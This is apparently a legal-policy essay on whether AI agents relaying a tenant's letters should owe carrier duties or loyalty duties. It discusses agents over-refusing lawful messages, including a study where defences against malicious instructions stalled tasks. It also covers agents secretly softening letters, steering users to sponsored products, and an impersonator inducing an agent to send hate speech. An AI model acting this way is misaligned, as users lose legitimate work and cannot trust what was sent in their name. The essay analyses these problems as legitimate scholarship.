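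Besanson and Celani (2026) propose a test for discrimination in *The Inference Bottleneck*. An auditor would repeatedly send comparable requests from the provider's own products and from outside customers, and investigate if, for example, denial rates differed by more than 15% over a week without a documented reason. An auditor could adapt this test to users' messages by sending a model pairs of letters that differ only in their politics. This would show whether the model refuses one side more often, which no individual user could discover from her own letters.

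### Does an AI company offer to serve everyone?

A common carrier takes on its duty by offering to serve the public. AI companies seem to offer less, since they publish rules about what their models will not do. Yoo made this objection about social media companies, which also have content rules, in *What's In a Name?* (2023). He thinks the public offer is the only valid test of a common carrier under judge-made law, and that firms can avoid the status "simply by making individualized decisions about what types of content to carry".

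Volokh had anticipated this objection. He wrote that platforms make such decisions about only a tiny fraction of posts, so they come close to the traditional definition of a common carrier. He also argued that announcing an exclusion does not always make it lawful. For example, the law barred railroads from discriminating among passengers by race, whatever their policies were.

AI companies are in a similar position. Almost anyone can sign up for an agent at a published price without negotiating, and the newest models refuse few harmless requests. The companies treat customers much as a carrier does, but they decide about messages individually.

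Yoo probably has the better account of current law, which gives a lot of weight to a company's own policies. But if a company can escape the duty by adopting a content policy, we can't use the test to decide whether it should have adopted one. Yoo himself cites the scholar Thomas Nachbar, who calls the test "conspicuously empty".

### Do AI companies have enough power?

Three companies dominate the sale of access to models. Ramzanali and Rajan cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on such access in 2025, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% and Meta 8%. These figures partly reflect the popularity of coding tools, and the companies' shares of the letters that AI agents relay for people could be quite different.

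A critic can answer that the lead changes quickly, since OpenAI had half of this market at the end of 2023. Users can also download open-weight models, which a company cannot easily stop them from using afterwards. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that a series of short monopolies can still do lasting damage, and that some open models, such as Meta's Llama, have licences that could restrict large customers. Our tenant is also unlikely to install a large model on her own computer just because her agent refused one letter.

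This dispute matters less than it seems, given the history of common carriage. Yoo finds that English law did not traditionally require a common carrier to be a monopoly, and that the American scholar Bruce Wyman first proposed that requirement in 1904. Volokh similarly points out that mobile phone companies compete for customers but are still common carriers for voice calls.

Still, the duty is worth more to people who have no other way to send a message. The carrier comparison fits forwarding best, but the tenant can forward a message herself. It fits translating and composing less well, and those are the tasks she most needs help with. This mismatch could change if people give agents control of their whole mailboxes and stop sending messages themselves. For now, it weakens the case for a law more than the case for a voluntary norm.

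### Is the provider indifferent to what it carries?

AI companies deliberately train their models to follow values, but some carriers also cared about the content they carried. Verizon did not want to carry an abortion rights group's texts, and Mountain Bell did not want to carry recorded sexual messages. The law required neutrality for some services partly because companies might not choose it.

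A company may also fear that people will blame it for a message it carried but disliked. Yoo thinks this matters in constitutional law because he reads the Supreme Court as letting the government require a property owner to host other people's speech when reasonable observers would not attribute that speech to the owner. For instance, a shopping centre had to admit people collecting signatures, but the organisers of a parade could exclude a group whose presence would have changed the parade's message. Yoo thinks social media companies are more like the parade, because the public blames them for what they carry.

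The tenant's letter is a good candidate for carriage under this test. It has her name at the bottom, and her landlord is no more likely to attribute it to OpenAI than to the maker of her word processor. But he would think the same of a letter the agent had composed, so the test doesn't show that the provider must compose one.

### Does understanding the message make a difference?

Unlike a telegraph clerk, an agent that translates a letter has to interpret it, so its provider can't claim that it had no way to notice a threat. But relay operators and court interpreters also understand what they hear, and they still have to repeat it. Like them, an agent can understand an accusation without knowing whether it is true.

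The objection is stronger when the agent does know, such as when the tenant has mentioned finding the missing money behind the sofa. But even a telegraph company might have lost its protection because of what a clerk happened to know. So the agent's understanding doesn't make the comparison fail, though an agent that remembers months of conversation will have relevant knowledge more often than a clerk did.

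### Can a carrier change the words?

Yoo concludes that the Communications Act limits common carriage to "dumb pipes" that exercise no editorial judgement. The FCC read the Act in much the same way when it classified text messages. An agent that translates or polishes a letter does not fit the "dumb pipe" description.

But Congress applied carrier duties to relay services, which turn speech into text and sign language into English. A service can therefore change every word and still owe the caller a carrier's duty, if it aims to preserve the caller's meaning.

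Polishing is harder to defend this way because its purpose is to change the message. When the agent composes a letter, there may be no earlier text to preserve.

### Where an agent stops being a conduit

The American and European conduit tests depend on who starts a transmission, who chooses the recipient, and whether the service selects or changes the content. Lawmakers wrote them for networks, and a court might decide that the email company transmits the letter and the agent only prepares it. If the tests do apply, these are the probable results.

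| What the agent does | Who starts it and chooses the recipient | What happens to the content | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards the tenant's letter to an address she gives | The tenant | Nothing | Passes, if the agent meets the limits on keeping copies |
| Forwards it to whoever handles repairs | The tenant starts it, but the agent chooses the recipient | Nothing | Fails on the recipient |
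| Translates and sends it | The tenant | The agent replaces all the words | Fails on modification |
| Polishes and sends it | The tenant | The agent changes the wording and perhaps the force | Fails on modification |
| Composes a letter from "tell him I'm leaving" | The tenant | The agent selects most of the content | Fails on selection |
| Negotiates over the deposit | The tenant starts it, but the agent decides when to reply | The agent chooses offers and arguments | Fails on selection, and perhaps on starting some messages |

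Even the first result is uncertain if the provider has a content policy, because a company that refuses some letters arguably selects the ones it sends.

An agent that fails these tests loses a legal shield, but this doesn't show that it should be free to refuse messages. A court interpreter would also fail them, because her job is to replace the speaker's words. One practical problem is that a law could require a provider to translate an accusation and still leave the provider liable for the translation.

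Section 230 might not fill that gap. A commentator quoted in Reason expects that it "will not be a defense" when ChatGPT creates the content. Volokh has warned that immunity for a chatbot's own libels would leave the victim with nobody to sue. That worry is much weaker when an agent accurately translates a user's libel, because the victim can sue the user. A legislature that imposed a duty to translate should therefore also protect accurate translations.

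### What does the label add?

So far the comparison holds for some tasks and fails for others, which is roughly what Reid would expect. He calls common carriage an "attractive nuisance", a legal term for a hazard that tempts children in, such as an unfenced pool. He worries that the phrase "common carriage" lets judges and legislators skip three difficult decisions: which companies count as carriers, what rules they must follow, and whether the First Amendment's protection of free speech permits those rules.

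The carrier comparison is useful for AI agents if it is applied to one activity and one duty at a time. A company could be a carrier when it forwards letters but not when it writes them. A legislature could require it to accept all customers, to treat them the same whatever their opinions, or to leave their words unchanged, and could impose any one of these duties without the others.

Reid also describes how the internet separates networks from the applications that run on them. American policy debates focused on neutrality for networks and left applications mostly free. AI agents are applications, but that doesn't necessarily count against carriage. Email is an application too, and most people would be shocked if their email program rejected a letter for calling a landlord greedy.

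Yoo argues that calling a company a common carrier does not reduce its First Amendment rights, because courts look at what the company does, not what a legislature calls it. Market power doesn't reduce those rights either. A newspaper may refuse to print a politician's reply even if it is the only paper in town. The Supreme Court treated cable companies differently because each controlled the only cable into a subscriber's home. No AI provider has that kind of physical control over a person's communications.

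Yoo also rejects the theory that companies must act as carriers in return for government favours, unless the government stated those terms when it granted the favours. That is a problem for Vryonis's argument that AI companies owe society neutrality because they trained their models on humanity's accumulated knowledge, since nobody set that condition when the companies collected their training data. The argument may still have some moral force, but it supports payment or wider access at least as well as a duty to relay users' content.

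Volokh is more optimistic about a carriage law, but only for some functions. He thinks the government could probably stop a large platform from discriminating by viewpoint when it hosts posts for people who choose to look at them. The platform could still choose which posts to recommend. Delivering a letter to a named person involves even less editorial choice than hosting, so his distinction favours a duty to relay the letter. It doesn't support a duty to write the letter, because writing is further from hosting than recommending is.

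### Moody v. NetChoice

The Supreme Court considered some of these arguments in 2024. Florida and Texas had passed laws in 2021 restricting how large social media companies moderate posts, and both legislatures compared the companies to common carriers. Florida's law barred the companies from removing political candidates, and Texas's barred them from discriminating by viewpoint. NetChoice, a trade association, challenged both laws. One federal appeals court ruled against Florida's law, and another upheld Texas's.

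On 1 July 2024 the Supreme Court voted 9–0 to set aside both decisions, as SCOTUSblog's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* records. NetChoice had challenged the laws as a whole, so the lower courts should have examined everything the laws covered and compared the unconstitutional applications with the rest. Instead, they had looked mostly at the companies' main feeds.

Justice Kagan's opinion still gave the lower courts guidance. According to the summary published with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the First Amendment can protect a company that compiles and curates other people's speech from having to include messages it prefers to exclude. A state also may not interfere with private speech to create what it considers a better ideological balance.

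The passage most relevant to AI agents is about direct messages. Kagan wrote that "one might think" curating a feed and transmitting direct messages "involve different levels of editorial choice", so that only the feed is an expressive product, in a passage quoted on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy. The Court had no ruling on direct messages to review, and Lawfare lists them among the matters it left to the lower courts. Justice Alito, in a concurrence that two other justices joined, called the broader statements about free speech "nonbinding dicta".

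If a state law forbade AI providers to refuse any lawful message, a court applying *Moody* would have to consider each activity the law covers. Forwarding the tenant's letter is much like transmitting a direct message, so this part of the law might survive. Translation is less certain, but a faithful translator makes few editorial choices about what to say. The law would be weakest where it required a model to compose a message, because the company would then have to produce words it objected to. A law limited to text the user supplied would be much easier to defend than one covering everything an agent does.

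The legislature's reasons could matter too. A state that passed such a law to correct a supposed left-wing bias in AI would invite the objection that it was imposing its own ideological balance. Volokh argued in 2021 that legislators' concern about bias against particular views would not by itself make a neutral rule unconstitutional. After *Moody*, legislators would be wise to justify the law as protection for users' messages and not mention chatbots' politics.

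### Is AI output speech?

Courts have not settled how the First Amendment applies to AI output, and AI companies have begun to invoke the amendment. In July 2026, according to Techdirt, Grok's maker xAI challenged a Minnesota law against "nudification" tools, which produce fake nude images of real people. OpenAI has raised a free speech defence in a federal lawsuit over a shooting at Florida State University. A victim's widow says ChatGPT helped the attacker plan the shooting, and Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she disputes the defence.

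These cases concern what models create for users. If a company succeeds in claiming this output as its own speech, it will have a harder time calling itself a carrier of that output. It could still be a carrier when it forwards letters, since the D.C. Circuit has allowed a firm to be a carrier in some of its business and not in the rest.

In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) argues that AI output should be treated as speech because otherwise the government could decide what AI may produce. That is a serious worry about laws that ban certain answers, but it applies less clearly to relay, where the tenant is speaking and the provider may be the one stopping her. At a panel for congressional staff in September 2026, Megan Iorio of the privacy group EPIC said that some, but not all, of what developers do is expressive, according to a transcript from the Congressional Internet Caucus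 Academy (2026).

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, contends that a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are speech because developers exercise judgement in choosing the training text. Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein disagree, since no human writes the weights or can read them. Whoever is right, the dispute matters little here, because Paradis is writing about laws on the size, design and release of models. A duty to forward letters would not regulate the weights, and Paradis calls the questions about inputs and outputs "still mostly theoretical".

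A ruling in August 2026 suggests that some automated choices get less constitutional protection. California restricts personalised feeds for children, and Meta, YouTube and TikTok asked Judge Edward Davila to block the law. He refused. He found that the companies had not yet shown that their feeds were "expressive", because the feeds relied on algorithms that predict what users will find engaging. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) strongly criticises the decision. The decision is also hard to reconcile with Volokh's view that recommendations are the part of a platform's work that the constitution protects.

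The ruling gives little support to a duty to carry. A provider that writes down which messages its model should refuse, and explains why, has made a judgement about content, whereas a feed that shows people more of what they already watch may express very little.

*Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) sorts the chatbot bills of early 2026 into six groups: transparency, age checks, content safety, professional licensing, data protection, and liability. It has no group for duties to carry lawful messages or to treat viewpoints equally. The content safety bills could instead push providers to refuse more.

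The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Releases New Report on AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* defends child-safety rules partly by arguing that chatbots are "interactive and personalized, not public square platforms". But the duty to carry covered telephone calls, which weren't a public square either.

### Would a duty to carry help spammers and fraudsters?

The most practical objection is that criminals would also benefit from the duty to carry messages. An agent can send thousands of messages cheaply. It can also vary the wording, which defeats filters that look for identical text, and add details about the recipient that make a lie more convincing. Many fraudulent letters, such as a request for money from someone pretending to be a relative, contain nothing unlawful on their face.

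Supporters can reply that carriers have long blocked customers for their conduct without judging their opinions. Robocall filters work this way, and the sample bill by Ramzanali and Rajan has an exception meant for fraud and security threats. (Read literally, the exception says providers need not protect against fraud, when it should say they may.) Volokh notes that parcel carriers may have to watch for illegal shipments. In 2013 UPS agreed to forfeit $40 million it had received from illicit online pharmacies.

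This reply is convincing for bulk messages. A provider can stop the tenant from writing to 500 strangers whether she is criticizing a landlord or praising one. It should also consider whether the recipients wanted the message, because a limit based only on volume would have blocked NARAL's texts, which went to large numbers of people who had signed up for them.

The reply works less well for a single, carefully written fraud, because counting messages can't distinguish it from any other letter. A criminal can also spread his work over many accounts, or use an open-weight model that no company monitors. A duty to carry makes little difference if he runs his own model, since nobody could have refused him anyway.

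The scope of the duty matters more. A fraudster who has already written his letter can send it by ordinary email, so a duty to forward it would help him little. Agents help him much more by researching victims and composing a different story for each, and a duty limited to the user's own text would not require a provider to do either. Translation is the difficult case because it lets him reach victims whose language he doesn't speak.

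The fraud on IP Relay shows why a duty to carry needs a workable exception. When a caller tries one card number after another until a payment goes through, the relay company has a reason to stop relaying the call that is unrelated to the caller's opinions.

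## Would a duty of loyalty to the user fit better than a duty to carry?

A telephone company owes the tenant and her landlord the same service, whoever is right about the ceiling. A lawyer who acts for the tenant takes her side. He may advise her against sending a letter, and he keeps her secrets from the landlord. He was also free to turn her down as a client.

Many people who write about the law of AI agents prefer a duty of loyalty to the user. It is attractive here because the carrier comparison is weakest when an agent composes or negotiates, as lawyers and assistants do. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, distinguish a representative, who acts for one side, from a go-between, who moves between both. They also distinguish intermediaries that shape a relationship from neutral ones, which they call "content-independent pipelines". A telegraph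 company is roughly a neutral go-between, and a lawyer is a representative.

### What a human assistant owes

American agency law is mostly made by judges and differs between states, but courts and legislatures often rely on a summary of it, the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). An agency relationship begins when a principal shows that she wants someone to act for her, under her control, and that person agrees. The assistant can therefore decline the job. He can also quit later, even if he promised to stay, though he might owe damages for breaking a contract. His resignation takes effect only when the principal has notice of it, so he can't quietly stop working.

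Until then the agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit and "comply with all lawful instructions". He may not deal with her on behalf of an opponent, or use her confidential information for his own purposes or a third party's. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, add duties to take care and to tell the principal facts she would want to know. They also explain that an agent need not follow an instruction that would expose him to criminal or civil liability, but must inform the principal if he declines.

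Suppose our tenant employs a human assistant who speaks Portuguese. He should send her angry complaint as written, because it is lawful to be rude to a landlord. He should also translate the version with the slur, at least where the law does not forbid the word. If he can't bear to translate it, he can resign and say so. He should refuse to send the threat to break the landlord's legs, and tell her that he has refused. He may never send a gentler letter and let her believe it was hers, since that would breach his duties to obey her and to keep her informed.

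### The accusation of theft

The letter to the landlord's employer is harder, because a false accusation of theft can be libel, a tort (civil wrong) for which the victim can sue. Agency law does not excuse an assistant who commits a tort on instructions. According to Business Law Today, an agent is liable to the person he harms even if he was acting for someone else, and even if the principal is liable too. However, Saylor Academy says that an agent, who normally has to repay damages that his wrongdoing cost the principal, does not have to if the principal told him to do it.

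What the assistant should do therefore depends on what he knows:

- If he has good reason to believe the accusation, he should send it. He should also warn the tenant that the landlord may sue, because she would want to know that.
- If he knows it is false, perhaps because she told him that she found the money behind the sofa, he has no duty to send it and could be liable if he did. He should refuse and tell her why.
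- If he is unsure, he has to guess. Whether he would be liable depends on what the law of defamation requires him to have known, and he may reasonably decide not to take the risk.

A telegraph company would have treated the first two letters much the same way, but without offering advice. The two bodies of law differ on the doubtful letter. Under *O'Brien*, the company was liable only if its clerk knew that the sender was acting in bad faith, so it could send the letter without investigating. The assistant has no such protection. A rule that made AI agents loyal but left their providers exposed to libel claims could therefore lead the agents to refuse more accusations, including true ones.

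An AI agent can't be an agent in this legal sense because, as Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out in *Designing Loyalty*, the law treats software as an instrument of the person using it. They also doubt that courts would impose the duty on the companies behind the software without new legislation, because agency requires the principal to control the agent directly, and users don't control a developer. They want Congress to place a duty of loyalty on developers and deployers when an agent acts with a user's delegated authority, starting with regulated fields such as health care and finance, so the duty would not at first cover a letter about a leaking ceiling.

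### Who should the agent work for?

Kapoor and colleagues fear that the large platforms will control most agents and use them to watch people, steer their purchases and police their behaviour. They propose agent advocates instead. An agent advocate acts only in its user's interests and might run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. To make this possible, they call for public access to computing power and independent models, open standards, and rules that stop platforms from shutting out competitors.

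The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* summarises a report by Sally Hubbard that raises a similar concern. An agent that buys an airline ticket might take a cut, and one that answers questions about politics might filter the news for hidden reasons. Hubbard wants AI agents that do the work of human agents to owe the same fiduciary duties, meaning legal duties to put the client's interests first. At a minimum, users should know when an agent is working for a corporation instead of for them.

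Loyal agents are not much use if websites lock them out. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, propose three principles for access:

- Delegation: someone who is entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an authenticated agent.
- Transparency: platforms should publish their policies on agents, and an agent should make clear who sent it and why.
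- Proportional restriction: platforms should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms, and by the least restrictive means available.

Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* would turn some of these ideas into federal law. It would give users the right to appoint agents to act for them on online platforms with more than 50 million American customers, on the same terms as the users themselves. Companies offering such agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which could remove them from the register for breaking the rules. A platform could refuse an agent that repeatedly facilitated fraud.

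The agents would also have "fiduciary-like legal obligations", according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*. They could not act to benefit themselves at the user's expense, cause her reasonably foreseeable harm, or go against her directions or reasonable expectations. They would have to act with ordinary care, keep records of what they did, and show her those records on request.

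Warner released a draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051. The U.S. Senate record lists him as the only sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Commerce Committee. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine described it as pending there and likely to change.

### Do the proposals cover a refused letter?

The proposals for loyal agents contain surprisingly little about an agent that won't send its own user's lawful message. None of Hubbard's five recommendations concerns it. Kapoor and colleagues come closest, warning that companies can use "alignment" techniques, which train a model to follow certain values, to limit what users are free to do. That describes an unwanted refusal well, but their agent advocate is meant to solve the problem by changing who controls the agent, not by setting a rule about which messages it must send.

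The principles of Pattison and colleagues apply to platforms that block agents, so they would help the tenant if her email service rejected her agent, but not if the agent rejected her letter. Part of their reasoning about delegation still applies here. They argue that a delegate needs no entitlement of its own because it exercises the principal's. If the tenant may insult her landlord by email, she should be able to do it through an agent. But her right to use an agent doesn't oblige any particular agent to accept the task, just as a right to legal advice doesn't oblige every lawyer to take the case.

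Proportional restriction is easier to adapt. A provider worried about the 500 letters to strangers could limit how many the tenant sends in a day instead of closing her account.

Warner's bill would probably forbid an agent from secretly softening her letter, because this would go against her directions. She could also ask for the agent's records and, if they were detailed enough, compare the letter it sent with the one she wrote. But the bill might not prevent an agent from refusing to send the letter. The most relevant duties in the June draft restrict how an agent may "access or manage" her online interactions, and an agent that declines to send a letter has arguably done neither. She might argue that a prudent assistant would have sent it, but neither the draft's list of duties nor the official summary mentions refusing lawful content.

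This gap is understandable. Goodman (2026) notes in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that the bill is about commerce, so it avoids the most serious First Amendment arguments. The people behind these proposals are mainly worried about agents that spend the user's money badly or sell her data. An agent that is reluctant to relay her language poses a different problem, and its provider may have no financial motive.

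### Can a loyal agent overrule her for her own good?

An agent that must act for the tenant's benefit may conclude that she would be better off without the letter, because she might lose her lease over it. The agent could then withhold the letter and describe this as loyalty.

Ordinary agency law mostly prevents this. Under the *Restatement*, an agent has authority to do what he reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what she has communicated to him, not on what he thinks is good for her. An assistant who thinks the letter unwise should tell her so, and if she still wants it sent, he should send it or resign. OpenAI's rule for an angry email leads to almost the same result, since it lets a model mention that the user might regret sending it but not decide for the user.

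Genasci Smith and colleagues offer a second safeguard by limiting the duty to the delegated task. An agent asked to deliver a user's letter to her landlord owes her prompt and accurate delivery, but not a good relationship with the landlord.

Warner's bill is weaker on this point than the law it borrows from. It forbids an agent to ignore the user's directions or to manage her interactions in a way that will cause her "any reasonably foreseeable harm". Suppose the landlord has said he won't renew the lease of anyone who threatens him with the housing authority. Sending the complaint would foreseeably harm her, and secretly changing it would ignore her directions, so the provider's safest course is to refuse.

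The tenant could not solve this by accepting the risk, because the bill bars waivers of these duties "by any form of user consent". The *Restatement*, in contrast, lets a principal consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, provided that the agent has acted in good faith and told her the important facts. Warner has a good reason for the ban, since companies would otherwise bury a waiver in their terms of service. But that concern doesn't apply when a user is warned about a specific message and replies "yes, I know, send it anyway", so the bill should treat such an instruction as valid consent.

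Even a well-drafted duty of loyalty would leave a problem of proof. Goodman observes that an agent may have to infer what its user wants, and that it may be hard to tell an honest mistake from a company favouring itself. Suppose a provider dislikes controversy and its agent changes the tenant's "greedy liar" to "unresponsive landlord". The provider can say the agent was trying to help her get the ceiling mended. Under a carrier norm this excuse is irrelevant, and anyone can check compliance by comparing the letter she wrote with the one delivered. I think this is the best reason to keep a carrier norm for finished text, even if agents otherwise owe a duty of loyalty.

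### What does the landlord get?

Riedl and Desai (2025) argue in *AI Agents and the Law* that computer scientists have paid too little attention to the people an agent deals with, although agency law covers them extensively. Agency law makes agents answer for their own torts, as with the libel, and protects people who rely on what an agent tells them. If the tenant's human assistant writes that the tenant is leaving on 1 March, and the tenant has said or done something that gives the landlord reason to believe the assistant speaks for her, she may be held to that date once the landlord finds a new tenant. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that Warner's bill does not settle when an AI agent can bind its user in this way.

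These rules protect the landlord from false accusations and unreliable promises, but not from unpleasant letters. A loyal agent has more reason than a carrier to make a letter effective. If the tenant wants the landlord to feel ashamed, the agent may help her word the letter to do that. It will also conceal that she would settle for half the deposit.

Perfect loyalty could be dangerous too. Cheong and colleagues warn against an agent that ignores its provider's safety limits to serve its user, which other researchers have called an "AI henchman". Under agency law, loyalty has never required anyone to commit a crime. That limit works for the threat, provided the agent recognises it as a threat and refuses.

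A carrier norm doesn't give recipients much either. The landlord has to receive the slur under either norm, and strangers need a separate rule to protect them from bulk messages. Existing property law may not help them. Pattison and colleagues cite *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), in which a man had emailed tens of thousands of Intel's employees. California's highest court held that he had not trespassed on the company's servers, because he had not damaged or impaired them.

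But protection for recipients is easier to add to a carrier norm than to a duty of loyalty. If a landlord asks a carrier to stop delivering someone's letters, the carrier can agree without betraying the sender, because it never took the sender's side. A lawyer who stopped writing to the other side merely because they asked him to would be failing his client.

### One company, both sides of the quarrel

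An AI agent answers to more people than a human assistant usually does. In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) call developers, platforms and advertisers "shadow principals" when a system reflects their aims as well as the user's. Cheong and colleagues conclude that such a system cannot be loyal in the legal sense, because several companies have shaped it before the user types anything. They cite a test of 23 models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents.

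This is a good argument against assuming that agents are loyal, but not against requiring their makers to behave better. Human agents also have conflicts of interest, which is why the law has rules about them. Genasci Smith and colleagues would make companies disclose commercial relationships that could influence an agent, and forbid them to steer users towards their own products in ways that materially harm the users' interests. The same approach would help a tenant whose repairs assistant comes from her landlord's management company. Under the *Restatement*, a human in that position would have to tell her about the connection to the landlord and get her consent before acting for her.

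Enforcement is a more serious difficulty. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) doubts that ordinary penalties, such as fines and social disapproval, would work on an AI agent, which has no money or reputation to lose. The penalties would have to fall on companies. Yet users often can't tell when an agent has been disloyal, and each loses too little to justify suing, so Genasci Smith and colleagues don't want to rely on private lawsuits alone.

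A duty of loyalty also creates a conflict when both sides use the same company's agent, as the tenant and her landlord might. A telephone company can carry both sides of a quarrel without difficulty, but the *Restatement* requires someone who acts for both parties to a transaction to tell each of them any facts that would reasonably affect their judgement, unless they already know those facts or don't want to know them. Read literally, this could mean telling the landlord how little of the deposit the tenant would accept.

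The sensible solution is to treat the two agents as separate representatives and keep their information apart. Kapoor and colleagues imagine a similar arrangement, in which each party to a transaction has its own agent. Users could trust this separation most easily if each agent ran on its user's own machine. If both ran on the provider's servers, the tenant would have to take the provider's word that the landlord's agent could not access her conversations.

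Both duties assume the agent knows whose message it is handling. Cheong and colleagues describe a case in which an impersonator got an agent to send hate speech to its owner's contacts. An agent that relays every word faithfully, or is completely loyal to the person it takes to be its owner, makes the harm from such impersonation worse.

### Where the two duties agree and where they part

| The situation | A carrier | A loyal agent |
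|---|---|---|
| The agent would like to soften her letter without telling her | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| The agent secretly favours the landlord | Forbidden as an unfair preference | Forbidden unless she consents after learning the facts |
| She may regret a lawful letter | Sends it without comment | Warns her, then follows her decision |
| The accusation of theft is doubtful | Sends it, with protection from liability | May refuse, because it could be liable |
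| The provider no longer wants her as a customer | Must keep serving her, with exceptions such as unpaid bills | May stop, if it tells her |
| Someone asks what she wrote | No duty of secrecy in the basic definition | Must keep it confidential |
| A recipient asks strangers to stop writing | Can stop without betraying the sender | Has to put the sender's interests first |

The agreement in the first two rows matters because it holds however the rest are settled. A provider should forbid silent changes and hidden agendas whether it sees its agent as a telephone line or a personal assistant. Court interpreters also accept the ban on silent changes, although they belong to neither side.

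A duty of loyalty handles advice and secrecy better than a duty to carry does. The tenant benefits from a warning that she is free to ignore, and she would expect her agent to keep her letter confidential. Loyalty also gives the agent a reason to bargain well, which a duty to carry does not.

A duty to carry protects access better than a duty of loyalty, which protects only people who have an agent. Human agents can decline a client because they dislike what she wants to say. That does little harm when there are thousands of lawyers with different views, but it does more when a handful of companies supply most of the agents and the tenant can't write to her landlord in Portuguese without one.

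## What rule would tell an agent when to send, ask, hand back or refuse?

Three rules could help an agent decide what to do with a letter it won't send, a question that neither a duty to carry nor a duty of loyalty settles.

The simplest rule is that the agent passes on any message the law allows, whatever the provider thinks of it. Vryonis draws a similar rule from the telephone network in *LLMs Should Be Common Carriers*. Under this rule, users could predict what would happen to their letters. But the agent would need to know what is lawful, and it would have to treat a letter the tenant wrote the same as one the agent composed from three words.

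A provider could instead apply its full content policy to every message, as if its model had written it. Nobody could get round the policy by typing a forbidden sentence and asking for a translation. OpenAI doesn't go this far, since its transformation exception lets models translate text they would not write themselves. But under a full policy, the provider's view of acceptable language would determine what a tenant could tell her landlord through the agent, and the provider could change that view suddenly.

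The third candidate is a graded rule. The agent presumes that it should relay the message faithfully, and the presumption weakens as three things grow: the agent's own contribution to the text, the severity of the harm the message could do, and the number of recipients who did not ask for it. This rule is a synthesis of carrier law, interpreters' codes and the research on models. It is not an established standard, and it needs some limits to work:

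- A large contribution lets the agent decline to write something, but not to forward the same words if the user wrote them.
- A large number of recipients justifies limiting a mass mailing, but not blocking a letter to one person.
- Severity means what could happen to someone, such as an injury or the loss of their savings. It does not mean how unpleasant the words are, because a provider that disliked controversy could then call any letter severe.
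- However weak the presumption becomes, the agent may not change the message without telling the user.

### Four responses

An agent that follows the graded rule can respond in four ways:

1. Send the message.
2. Send it after one question, if the user still wants to.
3. Hand the text back. The agent finishes the work on the text, such as a translation, and gives it to the user, who can send it herself.
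4. Refuse, and say so.

Handing back is the least familiar of these options. When a telegraph clerk returned a telegram, the customer was left with nothing useful because she had no wire of her own. But the tenant usually has an email account. If the agent translates her letter and returns it without sending it, she has a complete version that the landlord can read, and she can decide whether to send it herself. If she wanted the letter forwarded unchanged, handing it back is hardly different from refusing, since she already had the text.

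This solution fails for some people who cannot speak and use a device to voice the text they type or select. *Who Puts the "Social" in "Social Computing"?*, a 2024 review, describes conversation partners who try to help by guessing what such a user will say, which often frustrates the user because the conversation moves on before they can correct the guess. *SocializeChat* (2025) adds that these users communicate much more slowly than others, and that editing suggested sentences can tire people with motor impairments. A device that handed back an insult instead of voicing it would leave its user silent, and even one question might make her miss the chance to reply. For her, the agent should voice whatever a relay operator would have to voice.

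Handing back also fails in automated work. If the agent sends letters overnight, nobody is there to receive one it hands back, and an objection to one letter can hold up others. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) reports a study of agents with defences against malicious instructions. When such an agent wrongly refused a harmless step, the software around it tried again, the same text triggered the same refusal, and the task never finished. The share of tasks that ran out of time rose from 13% to as much as 99%. An agent that works unattended should therefore set the doubtful letter aside, continue with the others, and alert the user in a way she will notice before her deadline.

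Finally, handing a message back fails when the user has no other way to send it. For example, a housing company might accept repair requests only through its own assistant. If that assistant hands a complaint back, the tenant has nowhere else to take it. A provider in this position should treat handing back as a refusal and hand back only messages it could justify refusing.

### Why most refusals could be mistakes

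Few ordinary messages are seriously harmful, so even an accurate filter can be wrong about most of the messages it flags. If 100 of a million messages are seriously harmful, a filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest stops 95 seriously harmful messages and 9,999 others. These figures are assumptions, but the pattern holds whenever seriously harmful messages are much rarer than the filter's mistakes.

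| | 1% wrongly flagged | 0.1% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages stopped | 95 | 95 |
| Harmful messages missed | 5 | 5 |
| Harmless messages stopped | 9,999 | about 1,000 |
| Share of refusals that are right | 0.9% | 8.7% |
| Harmless messages stopped for each harmful one | 105 | 10.5 |

The lower error rate is more realistic for the newest models, which refuse very few harmless requests in their makers' own tests. Even at that rate, more than nine in ten refusals would be mistakes.

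With the 1% error rate, the filter stops 105 harmless messages for every harmful one, so it is worth having only if stopping the harmful message does more good than stopping the harmless ones does damage. Many people would accept that to prevent a serious assault, but hardly anyone would accept it to prevent an insult to a landlord.

The same reasoning gives a threshold for a single message. Let p be the probability that the message is harmful, H the harm that stopping it would prevent, and C the damage done by stopping it if it is harmless. Stopping it does more good than damage when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, or p is greater than C/(C + H). If H is 99 times C, the agent should stop a message that has more than a 1% chance of being harmful. If H equals C, the chance should be more than 50%. One threshold for everything from rudeness to violence will therefore be too strict for rudeness,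 too lax for violence, or both.

These numbers also depend on how easily people can send letters without the agent. If the tenant can easily send the letter herself, a wrong refusal hurts her less, so C falls. But a malicious sender can send his letter just as easily, so a refusal also prevents less harm and H falls too. A provider therefore can't justify frequent refusals merely by pointing out that users have email.

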